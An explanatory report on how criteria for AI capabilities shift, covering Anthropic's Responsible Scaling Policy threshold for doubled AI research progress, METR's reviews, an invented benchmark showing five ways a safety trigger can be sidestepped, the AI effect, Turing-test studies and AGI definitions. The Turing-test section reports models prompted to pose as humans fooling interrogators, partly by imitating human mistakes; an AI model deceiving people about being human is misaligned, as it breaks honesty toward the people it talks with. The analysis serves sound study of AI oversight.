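# How definitions of a capability change once the capability arrives

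## How a capability word becomes a test, a threshold and a duty

Definitional drift is a change in what people count as having a capability as machines approach or reach it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers set criteria for calling a machine "autonomous", "intelligent" or "reasoning" while such machines were still far off, and some of those criteria went into technical standards, contracts and company safety rules. People often change a criterion when a machine comes close to meeting it.

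The safety policy of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has a threshold for the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed that threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

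The two were not far apart on the facts. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards a "no" for July. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator, using figures from the private version of the same report, and suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. More data about the models would not settle that disagreement over how to describe the figure.

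### The chain

To check whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" research, someone first has to say what they would observe if it had. This is an operational definition, which specifies the observation or test that decides whether something has a capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the central observation is as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two.

Progress is hard to observe directly, so people use a proxy, which is something easier to measure that stands in for it. The main public proxy in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. After October 2025, scores on the index rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of the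 tasks is spread give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

A different proxy gives a much higher number. In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its review in May had already found an earlier staff survey weak because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions (METR, 2026). But 12 and 1.9 need not conflict, since the first is about how much faster people work and the second about how much faster models improve. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, and labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in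 finding them, then the boost to labour must be roughly the square of that, four to nine times, and larger still once the easy discoveries are gone. Anyone who picks "researchers work twice as fast" as the test will therefore announce the capability much earlier than someone who picks "models improve twice as fast".

The last two links turn a measurement into an obligation. A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which something should follow. A trigger is the threshold together with the duty or right that takes effect there. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. AI developers collect these promises in frontier safety policies, their published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023. One duty at the doubling threshold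 is outside review. If Anthropic's risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one external reviewer must see a far fuller version and comment on it publicly.

### Fifty tasks out of a hundred

An invented example helps show where the steps from a capability word to a duty can fail. Suppose a developer promises to have an outside auditor examine its safeguards before releasing any model that does expert-level software engineering.

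| Link | In the invented promise |
|---|---|
| Word | "Expert-level" software engineering |
| Operational definition | The model does, unaided, at least half of the jobs a trained engineer can do in a day |
| Proxy | A fixed set of 100 such jobs |
| Threshold | 50 of the 100 solved |
| Duty | An outside audit before release |

A new model solves 55. On a plain reading the audit is due, but there are still five ways it may not happen.

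The developer can edit the promise so that the threshold is 60. A change of text like this is the easiest kind to catch because anyone can compare the two versions. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the RSP by July 2026 and logs the differences publicly.

Even when the wording stays the same, the verdict can depend on what "solved" means. Suppose the 55 includes every task the model got right on its first try. If the developer now takes "solved" to mean right three times out of three, the count might drop to 48. Such a change of reading can be nearly invisible, and often the developer is also the interpreter. At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. In the RSP's version log, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its February wording about doubling progress could have meant either faster-improving models or more productive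 researchers, and in April it rewrote the passage to make clear that it meant the first. On the second reading, and taking the staff polls at face value, the company would have been far past the threshold by October.

The tasks can also change. Some of the hundred have leaked onto the web, where the model may have picked up the answers, so the developer writes a hundred new ones, and the model solves 41. Replacing the tasks can be proper, since a leaked test measures memory. But the new tasks may also be harder, and an outsider who sees only the 41 can't tell. Anthropic did something similar in 2024, when it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks specified in its policy without first amending the policy. It disclosed the change that October and argued that the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability, namely doing work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic may well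 be right, though it was judging its own test.

A change of classification leaves the 55 unchanged but puts the model outside the rule. The promise covers models that the developer releases, so the developer calls this one a research preview, or keeps it inside the company and uses it to write code there. Real policies also depend on labels. Anthropic's policy requires the outside review described above only when a model is "highly capable" and a report is "significantly redacted", and the company's own leadership and governing bodies decide whether each label fits.

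A developer can also accept that its model has reached the threshold but change what the threshold requires, for example from an audit before release to a published report within six months. This doesn't change what counts as having the capability, but it belongs with the other changes because people who relied on the threshold lose the same protection. Anthropic's RSP changed in this way in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the older policy as pairing capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain level unless it could be certain of safety, and Semafor reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That reason is about competitors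 and doesn't depend on any new finding about the models.

These five categories of change (text, reading, test, classification and consequence) are this report's own, and they overlap. For example, Anthropic's clarification of April 2026 changed the text to settle how it should be read. The categories are useful to an observer mainly for knowing where to look, since someone who watches only a policy's wording will miss most of what can happen to it.

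### The seller's version

So far the developer has wanted a threshold that its model doesn't meet. Now suppose the model solves only 45 tasks and customers will pay much more for an "expert-level engineer".

The same kinds of changes can also help a company claim that the capability has arrived. The sales team can drop 20 tasks as badly worded. If the model failed all 20, its score rises from 45 of 100 to 45 of 80, or 56 percent. The team can count a task as solved when any one of ten attempts succeeds, which might lift the score into the sixties. It can also replace "expert" with "professional" and lower the threshold to 40 percent, or sell the product as an autonomous engineer although a person approves every change the model makes. If a contract entitles the developer to a bonus at 50 percent, the two sides can agree to pay most of it at 45.

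Drift therefore runs in two directions. It can make a criterion harder to meet or easier to meet, and the obvious guess is that whoever owes a duty at the threshold will push it up, while whoever gains a sale or a right there will pull it down. One company can do both at once, with different audiences. (Some changes have no clear direction: if a panel of engineers interviews the model in place of the 100 tasks, some models will gain and others lose.)

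The direction in which a definition changes is poor evidence of motive, though. Anthropic's threshold is met when the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling, and the words "or expect" make it easier to meet. Because of them, the company came under its own duties in November sooner than it would have through observation alone, against its apparent short-term interest. Including expectations is also reasonable because much of the evidence on acceleration arrives late, as Zinner points out. A developer that waits for the benchmark trend will make its safety decision after the research that the decision was supposed to govern. The drawback is that the determination now rests on forecasts, some of which outsiders cannot see.

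### What drift is not

A verdict can change without any drift in the definition. If a faulty grading script marked 55 answers right but eight of them were wrong, the true score is 47 and no audit is due. The developer has corrected a mistake without changing the criterion. Outsiders may find this hard to tell from a change of test, which is a good reason to publish the misgraded answers.

Vagueness that was there from the start is harder to deal with. The invented promise never said how many attempts the model gets. This does not matter while the best model solves 3 tasks in 100, because 3 falls short on every reading. A score of 55 is enough on some readings but not others, so somebody has to choose. A criterion can therefore look precise for years and turn out to be vague just when people need it. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude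 Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Filling such a gap seems to count as drift only where the choice displaces a reading that other people had reasonably relied on. If everyone took "solved" to mean solved once, switching to three out of three is drift, even if the dictionary allows both readings. If nobody had thought about it, the developer is finishing the definition. But it is doing so when the score is already known, which is grounds for suspicion even where it isn't proof of anything.

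The third thing to distinguish is ordinary scientific refinement. In 1983 metrologists redefined the metre as the distance light travels in a set fraction of a second. They chose the fraction so that existing lengths stayed the same to within the accuracy anyone could measure, and nobody had a duty that depended on the result. Capability tests are refined too, and a better test may not change the verdict on any borderline system. If it does, the refinement is also drift, and calling it refinement does not settle whether the change was justified.

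"Drift" is therefore a neutral word here. People who revise a criterion may have learned that it never measured what they cared about, or that meeting it would have consequences they didn't want. For weapons, cars and AI developers' policies alike, it is hard to tell which changes are learning and which are evasion, because the same revision can fit both descriptions. When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, it explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Any honest evaluator could give the same reasons, but so could a developer that had just seen a result of 55.

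## Why people change the criterion when a machine meets it

The meaning of "intelligence" has been changing for longer than any safety threshold has. Since the 1950s, people have named tasks they thought only an intelligent machine could do, and when a machine did one, they usually decided that the task didn't require intelligence after all. Researchers call this the AI effect.

In *Machines Who Think*, a history of artificial intelligence, McCorduck (1979) described critics who responded to each new program by saying that it wasn't thinking. In the 2004 edition, she also noted an "odd paradox" in which programs that worked became ordinary tools in the trades that used them, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they had not solved. In her view, such machines think if choosing among plausible alternatives and acting on the choice counts as thinking, but not if thinking is defined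 as something that happens only inside a human skull.

The best-known statement of the AI effect is a misquotation. "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet" appears in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which credits it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler corrected the wording in *CV*, a page on his website. He had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970.

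The misquotation is about a label for a research field. Software that reads printed text, for example, counted as AI while it was unreliable and was reclassified as office equipment once it worked, without anyone having to change their view of what a mind is. Tesler's own sentence is about what people take intelligence to be. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them, whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

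Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, who both worked on AI at MIT, attributed the change instead to people learning how the machine works. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that "intelligence" is our name for the problem-solving processes we don't yet understand, and he thought it right that its meaning should keep changing as we learn more. Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each piece stops seeming magical once somebody works it out, and people then call it just computation. If they are right, people should be slower to downgrade a system that nobody can explain. Modern neural networks are a rough test, since their makers cannot trace in detail how they reach an answer. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the psychologist Benoît Monin on the refrain that came with each new advance: "that's not real intelligence, it's just mimicry and pattern matching". People seem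 to have dismissed these advances without waiting for an explanation of how they worked, which slightly supports Tesler's view.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that a machine might think or to restrict their concept of thinking further. Others expected the first outcome. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might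 say that chess bored it and that it would rather talk about poetry.

In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue took a game from the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match it lost. Douglas Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Many others also changed their minds about chess. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had been a proxy for thinking and suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence.

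Douglas Hofstadter, who made Tesler's remark famous, also changed his criterion after a machine met it. In his defense, he had made a testable prediction that a machine would play championship chess only if it could also do everything else a mind does. When that prediction failed, he gave up the premise behind it.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who complain about moved goalposts are relying on a short argument:

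1. Doing this task well requires intelligence.
2. The machine does the task well.
3. So the machine has intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepted the first line before the machine came along but rejects the third line afterwards must give up one of the premises. A friend of the *Scientific American* writer supports the point with a thought experiment, arguing that most people in 1995 would call the intelligence of today's AI humanlike, perhaps superhuman.

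A few sceptics deny that the machine has met the criterion. An essayist in The American Scholar writes that Deep Blue "does not play chess at all". This is hard to defend, because Kasparov lost to it under the ordinary rules. If playing chess means playing it as a human does, then no machine could ever have met the criterion, and people should have said so in 1958.

Most sceptics reject the first line instead, and they have a good case. "Chess requires intelligence" can mean that humans need intelligence to play well, or that anything would. The argument about machines depends on the broader claim, but the evidence supported only the narrower one, because everyone who had ever played chess well was human. In people, skill at chess goes along with planning, conversation and learning new things, so it served as a proxy for them, but nobody knew whether the same would hold for a machine.

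A proxy for general intelligence can fail when narrow machines can meet it too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new machine is generally intelligent, and then it beats the chess champion. If 90 percent of generally intelligent machines would win but only 1 percent of narrow ones would, the chance rises to about 91 percent. If engineers can build narrow machines that also win 90 percent of the time, it stays at 10 percent. Before Deep Blue, people had never seen a narrow machine that strong, so they based the 1 percent estimate on their experience of human beings. That estimate became less accurate as engineers began to work on chess for its own sake. In 1997 John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, compared the result to geneticists spending decades breeding racing fruit flies and ending up mainly with very fast flies.

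People also had reason to doubt the proxy before the match, because how difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

But the reply worked so well against Deep Blue because Deep Blue could do nothing else. It is much weaker against one system that can discuss science fluently, build a website, translate speech and draft a will, which are the examples *Scientific American* gives. A sceptic can still say that each of these was a bad proxy. By then, though, the machine has a good part of the bundle of abilities whose absence discredited chess. (The time travellers' hosts in 1995 would be assuming the rest of the bundle too, and some of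 them would take their verdict back after a month of use.)

### Telling the reply from an excuse

Critics can say "the task was only a proxy" after any success, so the claim should be held to some standard. The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts* (2026), borrows a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether a change made to save a theory also predicts something new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune there. Earlier astronomers kept adding epicycles to an Earth-centred system, but these only accounted for observations they already had. By analogy, a critic who stops accepting chess as a criterion should say what would count instead, and build a test for it that a machine could pass.

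The blogger gives a good example, ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The leading models scored around 5 percent on the first version until OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent in late 2024. The second version came out in early 2025 and lasted about a year. The third, released in March 2026, requires a model to explore an unfamiliar environment and set its own goals. At the time of the essay, the two models it discusses scored below half a percent on this version.

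This defence of ARC-AGI is fair but incomplete. If someone builds a benchmark from tasks that people find easy and current models fail, those models will score near zero at release, however able they are, because the tasks were chosen for that reason. Such a test does involve a prediction about what progress would look like. But the low scores are weak evidence that today's models lack intelligence, and the supply of new versions doesn't show how far the models are from having it.

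Another useful check is to apply the new standard to people. *The Eternal Robot* (2020), an experiment on when a robot would count as equal to a human, starts from the worry that people will protect their self-esteem with claims such as "playing Go is no real intelligence because it cannot artistically play a guitar". The paper treats this as a plausible defence of human specialness, but the claim fails the check because nobody considers a Go champion less intelligent for being unable to play the guitar. "Mere pattern matching" fails too, as Monin points out, because humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. Hofstadter's revision does better because he had reason to believe that Kasparov thought deeply about things other than chess, but no reason to believe this of Deep Blue.

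### When the rules for a word run out

"Intelligence" may not have had a settled meaning that the machine either met or didn't, though both sides have so far assumed it did. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have what he called open texture. People have always used "gold" without difficulty, but if a substance passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, that usage wouldn't determine whether it was gold. Waismann distinguished open texture from the vagueness of a word like "heap", which a more exact rule would reduce, because no rule can cover every case that nobody has foreseen.

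The developer in the earlier example made a vague promise by not saying how many attempts a model gets, and one more sentence would have fixed it. A machine that is the world chess champion but can do nothing else is more like the strange gold, because people learned the word "intelligent" from creatures that have many abilities together, and this machine has only one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in 1958, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a working army truck that some patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that people who haven't foreseen a case also haven't decided what they want in it. When a motorised toy car turns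 up, somebody has to weigh quiet in the park against the children's pleasure, which is a choice even though it may look like reading the rule.

An official applying Hart's ban on vehicles in the park can ask what the ban was for. Nobody ever settled what calling a machine intelligent was for, which may be why people still argue over the word. A capability threshold is more like the park rule, because it triggers a duty and the duty has a purpose. Open texture also justifies fewer changes to a criterion than it first appears to. A car with a new kind of engine is still a vehicle. Similarly, if a system does everything a criterion lists, in roughly the way its writers imagined, arriving ten years early does not create a gap in the rule.

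Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he proposed judging the replacement by how similar it is to the old concept, how exact it is, how fruitful it is for stating general laws, and how simple it is. Zoologists had done this with "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. The narrower scientific concept let them say much more about the animals that remained, but they had not discovered that earlier speakers were misusing the word.

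Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills is an explication in this sense. It is more exact than the everyday notion and has led to tests. It also departs from ordinary usage, since a program that is highly skilled after enormous practice can rate poorly. A system that fails Chollet's test may still be intelligent in the sense Newell and his colleagues meant in 1958.

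P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the question about the old concept unanswered. Scientists can usually accept this, but it is a problem for someone who relied on a promise made in the old words, because the promise was about the old subject.

### What experiments have found

Studies so far conflict on whether people revise their concepts in this way. Erik Santoro and Monin ran five studies at Stanford with 5,111 people in total and published them in 2023. They began with 20 human attributes. A survey of 200 people confirmed that humans and AI seemed fairly close on ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering, and far apart on the other ten, such as having a personality, beliefs or relationships. Then about 800 people read an article, half of them about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of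 trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

The readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to the attributes that machines lack. They did not give lower ratings to logic or language, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Later studies in the series found the same rise when people merely heard that AI was improving, and tested whether participants were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. These results match only half of the goalpost charge, which also says that people come to value what machines can do less. Participants were also judging what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who use such tools every day would still react.

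*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, 240 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (the capacity to think and act), read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Those who read about capable robots rated the abilities as less distinctively human, with an average of 4.65, compared with 5.01 for those who read nothing and 5.20 for those who read about limited robots. The difference between the capable-robot and no-text groups was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. In the second experiment, people who read about capable robots also felt more strongly that the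 line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling accounted for a small part of the effect. Ratings of feelings and desires did not change.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Santoro and Monin's list included traits that people have long shared with machines, such as computation. This explains only part of the difference, because communication is on both lists. The rating scale may matter more. Someone who has just read that robots plan well could call planning more essential for robots without thinking it any less essential for humans, and on this scale the score would still fall. Asking about humans and robots separately would show whether this happened.

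People don't always emphasize the differences between humans and machines. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, AI with social and emotional abilities led participants to see people as less human, but the effect reversed when the AI had abilities incompatible with being human.

People can change a criterion even when nothing threatens their pride. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that a concept can shift just because its instances become rarer. They showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50 percent to 6 percent, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This still happened when students were warned and, in a study with 91 students, when they were told to stay consistent,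 with or without a $10 bonus for the five most consistent. Students' judgments shifted in the same way when threatening faces (48 students) and proposals for unethical experiments (84 students) became rarer.

The reverse case, in which examples become more common, may be the important one for AI, because impressive performances by machines have become common. Levari and colleagues tested this case once and found that when blue dots went from rare to common, students became less willing to call the intermediate ones blue. By analogy, machine work that looked intelligent when impressive work was rare would look ordinary once it was common, and the judge would not notice that the standard had changed. But the study had 22 students, about half of whom saw the increase, and it used only dots.

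Replications suggest that feedback affects whether a concept widens as examples of it become rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments, which were not fully independent because Levari worked on them. In data from 51 people online, the concept of blue widened as blue dots became rare, as before. When the same people were told after each answer whether it was right, the concept narrowed instead. The second experiment tested 48 people on rounded and bumpy shapes, and the widening appeared only in those who started with the version without feedback.

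*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 review by Albrecht and Spektor, cites work in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on shifting categories, and it favoured the category that had become common, the opposite of what the students in Levari's study did. That fits the feedback result, since the network had learned from correct labels. FORRT lists the original study as a candidate for replication, and a researcher there is looking for collaborators.

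### From students to institutions

Levari and colleagues apply their finding to organisations. They suggest that even well-meaning people may fail to see that they have reduced a problem because they judge each new case against the better conditions they created. But they did not test an organisation. Their students made hundreds of snap judgments in one session with almost nothing at stake, whereas an institution revises a criterion over months, in writing, and some of the people involved have a financial stake in the result. A threshold of 50 tasks out of 100 does not rise to 60 simply because the staff have seen many good models. Somebody has to edit it, and the blue-dot experiment can't explain that decision.

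Santoro and Monin's studies don't explain it either, because they measured individual opinions only minutes after people read an article. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute project on prolonged use, starts from the premise that little is known about the long-term effects.

The experiments apply more directly where an institution relies on someone's judgment, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. A grader deciding whether a model's work is "expert-level" is much like a student deciding whether a dot is blue. The grader often has no answer key, and Levari's effect appeared under that same condition. A sincere grader's standard may still have shifted, so good faith is weak evidence that the standard is stable. A developer could easily check for this by mixing unlabelled transcripts from last year with this year's and seeing whether the old ones get the same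 grades as before.

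## General intelligence, from the Turing test to the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

People who argue about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived are often using different definitions of it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). There are at least eight definitions, and Astra meets some but not others.

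### Turing's game

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is which. He set no pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of choosing correctly after five minutes.

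Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, worked up to this game in steps. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes their first version, a public online game in which each interrogator talked to a single partner. With the best prompt, GPT-4 convinced interrogators that it was human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which the figures were 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people.

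*Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025) reports results from the full three-party game. Each interrogator talked with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which was the human. Some interrogators were undergraduates and others were paid participants recruited online. When prompted to play a particular human character, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt, was chosen 56 percent of the time, a rate not statistically different from that of the people it was compared with. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* adds that without the character prompt, the two models fell to 36 and 38 percent. The older GPT-4o got 21 percent, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, which included a replication with 15-minute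 conversations.

Whether the unprompted models passed depends on the pass mark. If passing means doing as well as a person, which in this game is 50 percent, only the prompted models passed. Turing's forecast sets a lower mark, with interrogators wrong at least 30 percent of the time, and both models reached it unprompted.

The result did not persuade many people that machines now think. Bergen said the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and in his view the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Scientific American observed that the achievement barely made the news. Jones and Bergen have a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, because they had said much the same in 2023, when no model had yet matched people. Interrogators in that study decided mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits, and Jones and Bergen concluded that intelligence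 in the narrow sense isn't enough to pass. The later models succeeded partly by making the kinds of mistakes that people make.

Others had asked for a harder test long before. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with every candidate. Someone who dismisses a five-minute test with an undergraduate has changed their criterion if they accepted the short version in 2010, but not if they always had the two-hour version in mind.

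### What "AGI" has meant

Mark Gubrud, a physicist concerned about arms races, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Few AI researchers noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term caught on among people who thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative"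 because it implied that everyone else's work was trivial.

Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence mathematically in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They add up an agent's expected scores in every environment that a computer could simulate, weighting each score by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The formula is exact, but it would be useless in a contract because no computer can calculate K in general and the scale has no point at which an agent becomes generally intelligent.

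OpenAI's 2018 Charter shifted the definition of AGI from minds to jobs, describing it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition can depend on whether "most" is measured by jobs, wages or tasks. A model that outperformed people at every job that can be done entirely from home would not qualify by jobs or wages, since the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that such jobs made up 37 percent of US employment and 46 percent of wages. It may well qualify by tasks, because nurses and site managers also spend hours at a computer.

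Many people now leave physical work out of their definition of AGI, though earlier descriptions included it. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell explains that once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. These changes made the criterion easier to meet, which the usual complaint about moving goalposts overlooks.

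In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it comes in degrees and has no cut-off for AGI.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels to replace the single cut-off. The lowest is "No AI", followed by "Emerging" systems, which are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" systems match at least the median skilled adult, "Expert" ones the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" ones the 99th, while "Superhuman" ones outperform everyone. A system is general if it reaches a level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. People who disagree about what counts as AGI can therefore still agree on a model's level.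 But the paper did not list the tasks or specify how many a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, even the paper's 2025 update rated AI as "emerging", not yet "competent".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and lists tasks to test for it. The tasks cover ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. The tasks resemble those in tests for people, such as rotating a shape mentally or recalling a conversation from the day before. Only a score of 100 percent counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics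 and zero for storing new long-term memories. The project page gives no score for any later model.

The definition is unusually concrete, but its test is stricter than its wording, and many well-educated adults would fall short of a perfect score. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 percent describes someone who has mastered every area tested, not merely someone with a college degree.

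How to combine the ten scores is a separate choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weak areas to different degrees. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero on memory reduces its total from 57 to 0. If its memory score rose to 30 percent, the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

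It is also unclear how much help a model may have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether performance under a special prompt is enough. GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test halved without one. An engineer can also make up for a model's poor memory by having it write notes and read them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth, though people with bad memories also rely on written notes.

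### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the published argument about the strongest public models of late 2026 concerns GPT-6 Astra, so it can serve as the example here. It works directly inside other software, and OpenAI's examples include laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, credits the model with writing its own software tools during a puzzle game, but notes that it did not retain what it learned after the run ended. According to the magazine Information Age, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests based on Chollet's definition, publicly called Astra "meaningful progress" and said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

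In the table, "undecidable" means that the wording and the published evidence together don't settle the matter.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast (1950) | Met | GPT-4.5, a much older model, already fooled more than 30 percent of interrogators |
| Gubrud (1997) | Not met | OpenAI's examples are all computer work, and "any phase" of industry includes the factory floor |
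| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Undecidable | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no cut-off |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Undecidable | Computer work falls short of "most" by whole jobs; by tasks it might not |
| Chollet (2019) | Undecidable | No cut-off; the ARC Prize Foundation declines to call Astra AGI |
| Morris and colleagues (2023), "emerging" | Met | Todd reports that earlier models were already there |
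| Morris and colleagues (2023), "competent" | Undecidable | The paper lists no tasks on which to compare Astra with the median skilled adult |
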